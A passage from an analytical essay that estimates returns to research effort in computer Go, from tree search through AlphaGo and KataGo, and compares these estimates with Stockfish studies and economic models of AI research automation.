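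The number of people working on Monte Carlo tree search, the method that produced the gains, probably grew much faster than the number of Go programmers in general. Computer Go was nearly 40 years old in 2006, but this method was new, and Coulom and the MoGo team were perhaps three to six people that year. If all 24 to 43 people who wrote the programs Grace named were using it by 2013, its workforce doubled between two and 3.8 times. That implies an r of only 3 to 7, compared with more than 37 for Go programmers in general.

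The next window runs from March 2012, when Zen was 6 dan, to September 2015, just before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. Results in handicap games show no gain. On the server, Zen rose two ranks in the 51 months to June 2016. At that rate it gained 1.65 ranks over this window, or about 380 points at 230 a rank. Some of that rise probably came from neural networks that Zen's author added after the window closed, so 380 is probably too high. Subtracting 1.75 doublings of hardware leaves 2.0 for software. If strength did not rise, as in the handicap games, the remainder is negative, but A cannot fall while the old programs still exist, so the range is 0 to 2.0.

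Tournament entries in Japan rose from 16 in December 2011 to 22 in March 2015. If entries measure research input, that is 0.46 doublings, which puts r, the number of doublings of output per doubling of input, between 0 and 4.3. The KGS figures give no estimate because the input shrank by that measure. The leading team, Zen's, did not grow. The number of authors publishing on deep learning for vision doubled 3.2 times, and using that as the input puts r between 0 and 0.6.

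AlphaGo Zero's rating gives the largest gain from 2012 to October 2017, 3,256 points over Crazy Stone, which held the same rank in 2015 that Zen held in 2012. At 100 points per doubling, that is 32.6 doublings. If AlphaGo Zero's machine was equivalent to a thousand of Crazy Stone's, hardware supplied 10 of them and software the other 22.6. However, AlphaGo Zero's rating depends on games between DeepMind's own programs. AlphaGo Master's 60 straight wins against professionals give a more cautious figure. A program with less than a 95% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row less than 5% of the time, so Master was probably at least 510 points stronger than its opponents. If they averaged 3,500, Master was at least 2,080 points above Crazy Stone, which leaves 10.8 doublings for software under the same hardware assumption.

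The leading team grew from one or two people to 15 to 20, or 2.9 to 4.3 doublings, which gives an r of 2.5 to 7.8. The total number of Go programmers grew 2.2-fold to 2.7-fold, based on scaling Grace's 24 to 43 people by the rise in Japanese entries from 16 to 30 and adding DeepMind's team. That gives an r of 7.5 to 20. The number of authors on deep learning for vision doubled about 5.1 times, which gives an r of 2.1 to 4.4. The mixed input of people and computing power doubled 6.7 times, which gives an r of 1.6 to 3.4.

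After 2017, the best measure of A is the computation needed to train a program to a given strength. KataGo's second 2019 run needed one-fiftieth as much as ELF OpenGo, and its run that began in December 2019 was another 1.5 to 2 times as efficient. The total gain is up to 100-fold, or 6.6 doublings. ELF was probably inefficient, so a lower estimate uses the 9.1-fold gain that Wu measured feature by feature instead of the 50-fold gain. Multiplied by 1.5 for the later run, this gives 13.7-fold, or 3.8 doublings.

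Research input is hardest to count in this window. The leading team shrank from a group at Facebook to one person, so dividing by its growth would give a negative r. The tournament list ends in 2017, and KataGo's volunteers contribute computing power, not research. If the number of Go programmers no more than doubled over the two years, r was at least 3.8. The number of authors on deep learning for vision, growing at the same rate as before, doubled 1.8 times, which gives an r of 2.1 to 3.6. The number of AI papers on arXiv doubled 1.1 times, which gives an r of 3.5 to 6.2. No comparable measure of A exists for the years since 2020.

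Headcounts have become an even poorer measure of research effort since then. The AI researcher Eric Jang told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that, thanks to AI coding tools, work that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now costs a few thousand dollars in rented computing. Someone who rebuilds a strong Go program this way counts as one person, even though AI tools did much of the programming.

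| Window | Doublings of A | r, leading team | r, all Go programmers | r, AI papers or authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | 11.4–14.4 | at least 11 | at least 6.6 | 10–13 |
| March 2012–September 2015 | 0–2.0 | none, input flat | 0–4.3, or none | 0–0.6 |
| March 2012–October 2017 | 10.8–22.6 | 2.5–7.8 | 7.5–20 | 2.1–4.4 |
| 2018–2019 | 3.8–6.6 | none, input fell | at least 3.8, if input at most doubled | 2.1–3.6 |

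The last column uses peer-reviewed AI papers for 2006–2012 and authors publishing on deep learning for vision after 2012. The ranges cover only the uncertainties described above. If each doubling added 170 Elo points, the steepest slope that researchers' data imply, AlphaGo Zero's gain in the third row would be 9.2 doublings instead of 22.6.

Taken at face value, the table does not support a single r. With deep-learning authors as the input, the range of estimates for 2012–2015 lies entirely below the range for 2012–2017, even though the second period includes the first. This alone does not refute a fixed law, because the naive estimate assumes steady growth, and growth in computer Go was never steady.

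Erdil and colleagues report a naive r of 1.45 for computer vision, 1.51 for linear programming, 1.66 for reinforcement learning, 2.4 for chess and 4.17 for SAT solvers. Go from 2012 to 2017 falls within that range when the input counts deep-learning authors to include the research that DeepMind borrowed. When the input includes only Go programmers, Go looks several times more productive than any of these fields except perhaps SAT solvers.

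In *What AlphaGo Zero teaches us about what's going wrong with innovation*, the economist Tim Harford (2017) considered AlphaGo Zero an outlier. His simplest explanation for how such rapid progress could coincide with weak productivity growth was that the research behind the program is not typical of how people try to produce new ideas. The broad estimates suggest that part of the contrast comes from how people count research, since much of the ordinary research that made AlphaGo Zero possible took place in other fields and is not counted as Go research.

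### Why the choice of input matters most around 2015

In September 2015, the strongest publicly known Go program had been written by one or two people. In October, DeepMind's program, written by 15 to 20 people, beat a professional. Deep-learning research grew no faster that month than in any other. The three measures of input therefore changed by very different amounts when A changed most.

AlphaGo on a single machine was 961 points above Crazy Stone, equivalent to 9.6 doublings of computing speed. If its graphics processors made the machine 20 times as fast, hardware accounts for 4.3 of those doublings and software for 5.3. Dividing the software doublings by the doublings in the leading team's size since 2012 gives an r of 1.2 to 1.8. The number of all Go programmers, counted as before, grew 1.7-fold to 2.2-fold, which gives 4.6 to 6.8. Using the number of authors on deep learning for vision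 gives 1.6. A window that ends a month earlier understates r if it includes DeepMind's team, because the 15 to 20 people were already at work but had not published a program. The input then grows by 2.9 to 4.3 doublings and A by at most 2.0, so r is at most 0.7.

If A jumps 100-fold during a window, on top of any other growth, the jump adds 6.6 doublings. This raises r by 2 if effort grew tenfold over the window (3.3 doublings), and by 6.6 if effort only doubled. Both cases are close to what happened between 2012 and 2017, when the leading team grew about tenfold and the number of people writing Go programs slightly more than doubled. An analyst could defend either count as the measure of effort.

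Longer windows reduce this sensitivity only if research effort keeps growing, and it did not keep growing in Go. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in 2017, and two years later one person was making the leading advances.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that existing estimates of r for AI come from years in which computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains they attribute to software may have depended on more hardware. The same problem affects estimates for Go between 2012 and 2017. Adjusting for the hardware used in matches does not remove it, because DeepMind could not have trained its networks or tested as many designs on the machines that Zen's author used.

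### Promising results draw in effort

The naive estimate treats research input as the cause of progress, but progress can also increase input, because people join a field when it looks promising. Erdil and colleagues raise this problem for chess and say it could lead them to overstate or understate how much progress depends on input.

CGI Lab, a university group in Taiwan, lists who worked on its Go program and when. One person wrote the search code between 2011 and 2013, and the program still used it later. Three programmers and a supervisor joined in 2015 and two more programmers in 2016, and all five programmers worked on neural networks. They joined after there was evidence that the method worked, since Clark and Storkey and DeepMind had published their move-predicting networks in December 2014. At the UEC Cup of March 2016, the program won all seven of its preliminary games and finished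 sixth.

Entrants in that tournament rose from 22 in 2015 to 32 in 2016, its highest number. The 2016 event was held less than two months after DeepMind announced AlphaGo, though some of the new entrants had probably started earlier, when the first networks appeared. DeepMind may also have expanded its effort after its 2014 network did well, but it has not said when the AlphaGo team's members joined.

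A published success also makes later effort more productive. CWI, a Dutch research institute, hosts a list of the exhibition games played after each UEC Cup. In March 2016, two months after DeepMind published its method, the programs received a three-stone handicap against the professional Koichi Kobayashi. A year later, FineArt and DeepZenGo played the 7-dan professional Ichiriki Ryo without a handicap. Their developers had worked hard in between, but they had also read DeepMind's paper, so dividing the programs' gain by the developers' own effort would overstate what that effort achieved.

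The direction of the error depends on the order of events. For example, a small team might find an idea that raises A 100-fold in one year with no extra staff. Its success might then increase the number of researchers tenfold over the next two years, while A rises another fourfold. The naive estimate is undefined for the first year because input did not grow. For the next two years it is 2 doublings of A divided by 3.3 doublings of input, or 0.6. For all three years it is 8.6 divided by 3.3, or 2.6. None of these figures shows what would have happened if the extra researchers had arrived first.

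Economists usually deal with this by finding an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing the amount of research. Erdil and colleagues looked for one in chess but found none. In Go, a possible instrument is the Gifu Challenge's loss of its sponsors in 2007, which probably had little to do with how promising the programs looked. But the UEC Cup replaced it within the year and attracted more entrants, so there is no drop in effort to study.

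*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that empirical work on returns to software research has relied on flawed data and models. An experiment would avoid reverse causation because the experimenter would decide how much effort went in, regardless of how promising the field looked. KataGo's small scale makes such a test conceivable for Go. Several teams of different sizes could start from the same published program, with equal computing budgets, and try to reduce the computation needed to reach a fixed strength. That would measure λ, the effect of extra effort at a given moment, more directly than the historical record can. It would not measure how often a field produces an idea as important as tree search or deep networks.

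## Whether an idea production function can describe a jump

The naive estimate of r assumes steady growth, so on its own it cannot show whether the Jones law fails when efficiency jumps. Solving the law gives the rise in A that any path of research input, steady or not, can produce.

### How large a gain the law allows

Multiplying both sides of the law by A^β turns the left side into the rate of change of A^β, divided by β. Adding up the changes between two dates gives

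A₂^β − A₁^β = βθR

A₁ and A₂ are efficiency at the earlier and later dates, and R is the research accumulated between them, the running total of I^λ. If λ is 1 and I counts people, R is measured in person-years, so ten people working for one year add as much to A^β as one person working for ten years.

If efficiency A was negligible when the field began, A^β is proportional to the total research done so far, so multiplying A by 100 requires multiplying that total by 100^β.

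| β | Rise in total research for a 100-fold gain | New research needed, as a multiple of all earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.2-fold | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 9 |
| 1 | 100-fold | 99 |
| 2 | 10,000-fold | 9,999 |

These figures are minimums. If A has only doubled since the records began and β is 1, a further 100-fold gain takes 198 times as much research as was done over that period.

Suppose the same number of people have worked in a field for 40 years. With β at 0.5, A grows about 5% in the next year, and a 100-fold gain takes 360 more years. With β at 1, growth is 2.5% and the gain takes 3,960 years. The law therefore cannot produce a jump from steady effort, because the growth rate falls every year when β is positive and stays constant when β is zero.

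A negative β makes growth speed up under steady effort. A then rises slowly for a long time and shoots up after a certain amount of research, which could look like Go before and after 2015. But growth would never slow down again, whereas improvement in Go programs slowed after 2012, as did KataGo's efficiency gains during 2019.

The law allows a jump in A if effort also jumps. Suppose effort was constant for the 47 years from 1968 to 2015 and then higher for the next two. A 100-fold gain in those two years requires about 210 times the usual effort if β is 0.5 and about 2,300 times if β is 1. DeepMind's team was only 7.5 to 20 times as large as the one behind the leading public program. An increase of that size would raise A 100-fold only if β were between 0.06 and 0.13, which would mean that ideas hardly got harder to find.

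A β that low makes the earlier record harder to explain. With constant effort since 1968, the law would predict 0.3 to 0.6 doublings of A a year from 2006 to 2012. Go programs achieved about two a year, although the number of entrants in the main Japanese tournament barely changed. Monte Carlo tree search is therefore a harder case for the deterministic law than AlphaGo, because DeepMind had at least increased the effort behind the leading program.

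### Making progress random

Erdil and colleagues keep the Jones law but let the progress from each unit of research vary at random. They wanted a model to reproduce three features of efficiency series such as Stockfish's: an upward trend, small fluctuations around it, and an occasional jump. The standard model of a random trend, a drift-diffusion process, has the first two features but no jumps. They replaced it with a Lévy process, a random process that can include sudden jumps and whose gains over separate periods of equal length are independent and follow the same distribution.

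In the simplest version, accumulated research takes the place of calendar time:

A₂^β − A₁^β = β[X(R₂) − X(R₁)]

X is the Lévy process, and R₁ and R₂ are the research accumulated by the two dates. If X rises at the constant rate θ, this reduces to the deterministic law. Otherwise, the same amount of research can produce very different gains. More effort moves a field through the process faster, so a large gain is likely to come sooner, but nobody can predict when.

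For chess, Erdil and colleagues chose a stable process, in which gains over long stretches have the same kind of distribution as gains over short ones. Its parameter α determines how common very large gains are. At α = 2, gains follow the normal distribution and there are no jumps. Below 2, the chance of a gain larger than x falls roughly as x^(−α) for large x. At α = 1.5, a gain ten times as large is about 32 times as rare, while under the normal distribution it would practically never happen. They allowed only upward jumps.

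In the version fitted to chess, the random gains depend on the level of A as well as on effort. Gains of any given proportion arrive at a rate that rises with I^λ and falls with A^β, so a 100-fold gain becomes less likely as a field advances, unless effort grows to compensate. With α at 1.5 and β at 0.476, the value found for chess, a doubling is about 90 times as likely as a 100-fold gain.

In a process with occasional jumps, the average yearly gain is higher than the median, because a few exceptional years raise the average. In a drift-diffusion process the two are equal, and Erdil and colleagues warn that using one to model a series with jumps can give biased estimates. This matters for Go programs, which gained little in most years and a great deal in a few.

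Another choice is whether units of research done at the same time each have their own luck or all share the same luck. If each has its own, a team twice as large has twice as many independent chances. Go shows some of both. DeepMind's team made its own discoveries, but publishing them made every other Go programmer more productive. Erdil and colleagues find that the choice substantially affects their estimates of λ, β and r, and say that it should be based on data because theory offers little guidance.

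### The Stockfish test

The closest test of an idea production function on a game-playing program is a study of the chess engine Stockfish. In 2020 Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network, and its measured efficiency jumped. The change resembled AlphaGo's in kind, although Stockfish kept its own search method.

To measure A, Erdil and colleagues used a published rule for how many Elo points Stockfish gains from running faster. A rating gap of D points counts as an efficiency gain by a factor of e^(D/143), or a doubling for every 99 points. Grace found almost the same rate, 100 points per doubling, for tree-search programs in Go. Erdil and colleagues measured input as the average number of tests that developers completed per day on Fishtest over the previous month. Fishtest is the system on which volunteers' computers play test games between versions of the engine.

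With 255 data points for A, they estimated λ at 0.392 and β at 0.476, which gives the fitted r of 0.825. At these values, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by 31%, and doubling A slows it by 28%. The fitted r is little more than one standard error below 1, so the data do not rule out r = 1.

They also checked whether the number of tests helped to explain progress at all, by comparing the model with a version in which λ was zero, so that efficiency improves at random regardless of effort. A likelihood-ratio test rejected that version (p = 0.004). They then fitted both versions to the first 80% of the data and tested them on the remaining 20%. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the version with an effect of effort. That is a modest advantage, and they caution that other controls or a different specification could overturn the result.

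They chose the 80% cut-off so that the 2020 jump fell within the training data. Had the training data ended before the jump, both versions would have been fitted only to smooth progress, giving an α close to 2, which makes large jumps almost impossible. With the jump in the test data, the version with the slightly lower α would have scored better because it gave the jump a slightly higher probability. The test would not have shown whether effort matters. The cut-off affected only the comparison, since the estimate of 0.825 used the whole series.

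The same problem would affect any forecast for Go. Fitting a jump model to a smooth record gives an estimate that jumps hardly ever happen, so a forecaster using Go ratings from the 1990s would have given tree search almost no chance of arriving when it did. Even after two jumps, their frequency is uncertain. If effort was constant and jumps arrived at random, the 95% confidence interval implied by two jumps between 1968 and 2017 runs from an average of one every seven years to one every 200 years. The fitted Stockfish model is similarly uncertain. Erdil and colleagues simulated it repeatedly and found that jumps like the one in 2020 were rather uncommon.

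There is also much less data on Go than on Stockfish. The deterministic law has three unknown constants, so estimating it takes at least four measurements of A, and random variation adds more unknowns. Go has only a handful of usable dates, and A is measured for play before 2017 but for training afterwards.

When data are this thin, Erdil and colleagues use a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of plausible parameter values and narrows it using the available evidence. Their starting assumptions put r between 0.027 and 37.5 with 90% probability. A single average growth rate for reinforcement learning narrowed this range to between 0.46 and 3.67, with a median of 1.58. For SAT solvers, the range was 1.28 to 6.90, with a median of 3.54. They used a version of the model without jumps for both fields. Applied to Go, that version would treat AlphaGo's gain as part of a smooth trend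 with random fluctuations, and a single observation would not be enough to check the fit.

### Three accounts of the Go record

There are at least three ways to fit Go's history into a law of this kind.

| Account | Effort before a jump | Progress after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| One process with rare large gains | need not change | slower than before for the same effort, because A is higher |
| Separate parameters for each paradigm | moves to a new and still weaker method | fast at first, then slower as the new method ages |
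| Steady returns to a wider input | grows outside Go, especially in deep learning | continues in line with research in the wider field |

If Go followed one process with rare large gains, progress should have slowed after each jump. With the chess value of β, a 100-fold jump would cut the later growth rate for a team of constant size to about a ninth. KataGo improved much faster than this would imply. Training efficiency doubled at least 1.9 times a year during 2018 and 2019, while the efficiency of Go programs in play had doubled at most 0.6 times a year between 2012 and 2015. The contrast is weaker than these rates suggest, because they measure different kinds of efficiency and ELF's inefficiency probably inflated the later rate.

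Progress also stayed fast for several years after 2006. Better playouts and RAVE followed within months of the first tree-search programs. The Lévy process assumes that one large gain does not make the next more likely, but in Go large gains came in clusters, because a new method gave programmers many things to improve. These clusters are evidence against a single process, although one could still produce them by chance or because success attracted more researchers.

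The clusters are easier to explain if each paradigm has its own parameters. If programmers begin a new method with negligible efficiency and put constant effort into it, the Jones law gives a growth rate of 1/(βt), where t is the age of the method. A method therefore improves three-eighths as fast at age eight as at age three. Tree search was about three years old in the middle of the 2006–2012 window and about eight in the middle of the 2012–2015 window. Its measured growth fell from about two doublings a year to at most 0.6, less than a third of the earlier rate. This slowdown is somewhat larger than the law predicts, even though more people were probably working on the method by then, so tree search may have been approaching a limit.

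A new paradigm can also start out weaker than the old one, as random simulations did with Gobble and trained networks did before AlphaGo. On this account, someone trying to anticipate a jump should watch for weak programs that are improving quickly, instead of extrapolating from the strongest program.

An account that gives each paradigm its own constants can fit almost any record of progress. Three paradigms with three constants each require nine estimates, and Go's record has fewer than nine usable measurements. The account also doesn't predict when the next paradigm will arrive, so a law fitted to the current one predicts progress only while that method remains the best.

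The third account keeps r constant and uses a broader measure of research input. Deep-learning researchers made steady progress on methods that could judge Go positions, but no strong program used them before 2015. Go programs then improved all at once when DeepMind applied several years of outside research. If research input is measured by the number of authors working on deep learning for vision, the naive estimates for 2012–2017 and 2018–2019 overlap. The estimate for 2012–2015 is much lower, as would be expected if Go programs were slow to adopt the methods.

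This account is weaker for 2006. Deep learning played no part in tree search, and even a broad count of AI papers gives a much higher r for 2006–2012 than was estimated for computer vision in later years. The missing research might come from another outside field, such as the study of how to divide trials among options with unknown payoffs, which UCT draws on. But an analyst who picks a field after each jump can always make returns look steady. Erdil and colleagues suggest that any measure of input should at least predict progress better than a model in which effort has no effect, and they report that many measures fail this test. For American productivity, 66 yearly observations gave a p-value of 0.13, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and Go has far fewer observations.

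The accounts can also each be partly true. DeepMind might have brought in a method from a field with steady returns, and that method might then have produced fast gains within Go that later slowed.

### Data that could separate the accounts

DeepMind's dated internal ratings from 2014 to 2017 would show whether AlphaGo improved in one or two leaps or in many steps. Many steps over two years would favour a new paradigm or a larger research effort over a single lucky discovery. The ratings would need to be matched with the number of people and amount of experimental computing DeepMind used at each date, because a smooth rise in strength could come from a smooth rise in effort.

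Analysts could test the paradigm account with a yearly count of the people working on each method. They could then check whether growth under a method depends on the research done on that method since it appeared or on all past Go research. The two totals were very different in 2007, when tree search was a year old and computer Go was almost 40. If past work on tree search predicted later gains well and all past Go research predicted them badly, analysts would have good reason to count research from zero for each new paradigm.

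To test the role of outside research, researchers could take the network designs that were standard in image recognition each year from 2012 to 2016, train each one on the same Go positions with the same amount of computing, and combine it with the same search. If playing strength rose smoothly with the year of the design, the potential gain had been building up outside Go before DeepMind used it. If one design made a large difference and most others made little, the jump came from a particular discovery. This experiment would leave out changes in training methods, but it would separate the improvement in network design from DeepMind's work adapting networks to Go.

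Other games could help test whether steady research outside Go caused its jump. If it did, each game should jump when its programmers adopt neural networks, and those who waited longer should gain more at once. Stockfish adopted them in 2020, about five years after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. If large gains instead arrived independently in each game, we would not expect their dates to follow progress in deep learning. Only a few games have both long rating records and known adoption dates, so this comparison would be suggestive at best.

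### When no amount of computing power closes the gap

All three accounts need a value for A before and after the jump, but A has no finite value if the older program cannot match the newer one's strength with any amount of computing.

The estimate that Crazy Stone needed about 780 times as much computing power to match the single-machine AlphaGo assumes that every doubling adds 100 points. If the first doubling adds 100 points and each later one adds 10% less than the one before, closing the 961-point gap takes 31 doublings, or about two billion times the computing power. If each later doubling adds 11% less, the gains never total more than 909 points, so Crazy Stone never catches up. The existing tests are too imprecise to distinguish a 10% decline from an 11% decline.

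Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof implies that pure tree search can in theory reach any level of play, but not that it would reach AlphaGo's strength on any machine that could be built. A finite efficiency ratio has little practical meaning if it requires billions of times the world's computing power.

An analyst can compare the programs at a level both can reach, such as Crazy Stone's strength, where AlphaGo brought little or no gain in A. This keeps A finite but leaves out the part of the gain that people cared about. Alternatively, the analyst can count every 100 Elo points as one doubling, whether or not the older program could make use of the computing power. This also keeps A finite, but it makes A a rescaled rating instead of a measure of computing power saved. All the doublings of A for Go between 2006 and 2017 in the naive estimates depend on this convention.

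Stockfish's conversion rule depends on the same assumption across its 2020 jump. The assumption is safer there because chess engines with hand-written evaluation had long gained strength from faster machines.

The gain from a better method can also depend on how much computing power is available. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows this with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the computing power used in training. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A tenfold changes nothing, because the training run is too small to benefit. If T then rises to 100, capability reaches 10,000, compared with 1,000 under the old methods. An observer who did not know when the better method appeared would date the whole improvement to the year the larger machines arrived.

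This is close to Brundage's view that AlphaGo's method would have failed on the machines of 10 or 20 years earlier. The paper cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that methods for training AI models improved by a factor of 1.5 a year on small training runs and 2.5 a year on the largest ones. A single series for A hides this difference. If an analyst divides capability by computing power and calls the result software efficiency, part of that result is the effect of scale.

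*GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI of how AI automation could affect the economy, includes a related limit. In the model, an AI system can make up for less training by using more computing power when it runs, but only up to a point. With the default settings, 100 times as much computing at run time is worth ten times as much training. Citing a 2023 study of such trade-offs, the paper says that most individual techniques can shift only one or two factors of ten between training and use, and that beyond these bounds only a larger training run will work. If Go programs were similar, a program without a trained network could not match AlphaGo by searching for longer, and no conversion between search and training would be valid at AlphaGo's level.

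### How later models use the estimates

Economic models need a number for r, or for λ and β, and the Stockfish study is one of the few sources. *GATE* takes its software λ of 0.4 from Stockfish, "by far the best data" among the available sources. It measures effort in dollars instead of people or tests, so it multiplies 0.4 by 0.35, the assumed rise in labour for a given rise in spending, to get 0.14. It then divides 0.4 by 1.25 to get a β of 0.32, attributing to Erdil and colleagues the finding that returns are "on the order of 1.25" across several kinds of software.

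Erdil and colleagues estimate 0.825 for Stockfish, and their medians for the other fields are 1.08 for linear programming, 1.44 for computer vision, 1.58 for reinforcement learning and 3.54 for SAT solvers. They do not report 1.25, so that figure is a rough summary, and combining it with a λ from chess produces a law that does not fit any single field. With the β they found for chess, a tenfold rise in efficiency cuts later growth to a third of its former rate, compared with about half under the β in *GATE*. The returns to dollars in *GATE* are 0.14/0.32, or 0.44, so software efficiency doubles once for every 2.3 doublings of spending.

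Erdil and colleagues estimated λ with a random model that allows jumps, while *GATE* uses it in a smooth law that does not. *GATE*'s optional uncertainty component concerns investors' beliefs about how much computing power automation will need. New methods therefore arrive steadily in *GATE*, which may be a fair average over a whole industry but would describe a single program poorly.

*GATE* also sets a ceiling on software efficiency, A, and slows growth as A approaches it. The default ceiling is 10,000 times the starting level in the parameter table but 100,000 times in the accompanying text. With the lower ceiling, once efficiency has risen 100-fold, it grows half as fast as it would under the Jones law alone. The ceiling applies to "the current paradigm of deep learning", so the model describes slowing progress within one method and leaves out the arrival of another. The record of Go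 programs between 2006 and 2015 fits such a curve fairly well, but the jump that came with AlphaGo does not.

The worked example in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses values of λ and β close to the medians that Erdil and colleagues found for computer vision, 1.41 and 0.985. They estimated those medians with the version of their model that has no jumps.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham, uses a version of the naive estimate. It puts the growth of both software efficiency and research input at threefold a year, so r is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. The paper justifies this estimate by the smooth and steady growth of efficiency in the past, and says the formula would stop working if AI systems began to speed up their own development. It lists measuring r when growth is not steady as future work.

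The paper allows temporary bursts of progress, which it calls growth spurts, but it contains no random jumps. In one example, a system's total computing is the sum of what two algorithms use, and AI helps to improve only one of them. If the two use the same amount at first and one becomes 100 times as efficient, the total falls by only about half. The other algorithm then accounts for nearly all of it, so progress stalls until someone improves that one. In another example, a spurt ends when an algorithm nears its natural limit. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed.

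A spurt of this kind resembles the paradigm account of Go, because in both the returns change as one source of improvement runs out. The paper does not assume that λ and β stay constant, so in principle it can describe such a change. Predicting one would require knowing which part of a system will improve next.

The choice of r affects the paper's main result, on whether AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or computing power. Progress accelerates if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: r; the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point of AI capability; and 6.5, which measures how strongly capability responds to software efficiency. Capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. With r at 1, each point has to raise research effort by about 15% for progress to accelerate. The paper estimates the actual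 rise at 9%, based on reports from engineers at Anthropic that its AI model made them four times as productive, a figure that is very likely too high, according to the paper.

At 9%, the condition would be met if r were above about 1.7. The naive estimates for Go between 2012 and 2017 exceed that under most measures of input, as does the naive estimate of 2.4 for Stockfish. With the fitted Stockfish value of 0.825, the condition would instead require about 19%. The same Stockfish data can therefore put the result on either side of the threshold, depending on whether the analyst divides growth rates or fits a law that allows for the jump.

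The growth rate of A is just as uncertain. The paper's figure of a threefold gain each year covers only the first stage of training language models, and the paper cites a 2026 estimate of tenfold for all of training. If input still tripled each year, the tenfold estimate would put r at 2.1. But input has probably grown faster recently, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding systems rose 100-fold in six months. In a July note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the authors called the paper's calibration "very loose" and described it as a first draft.
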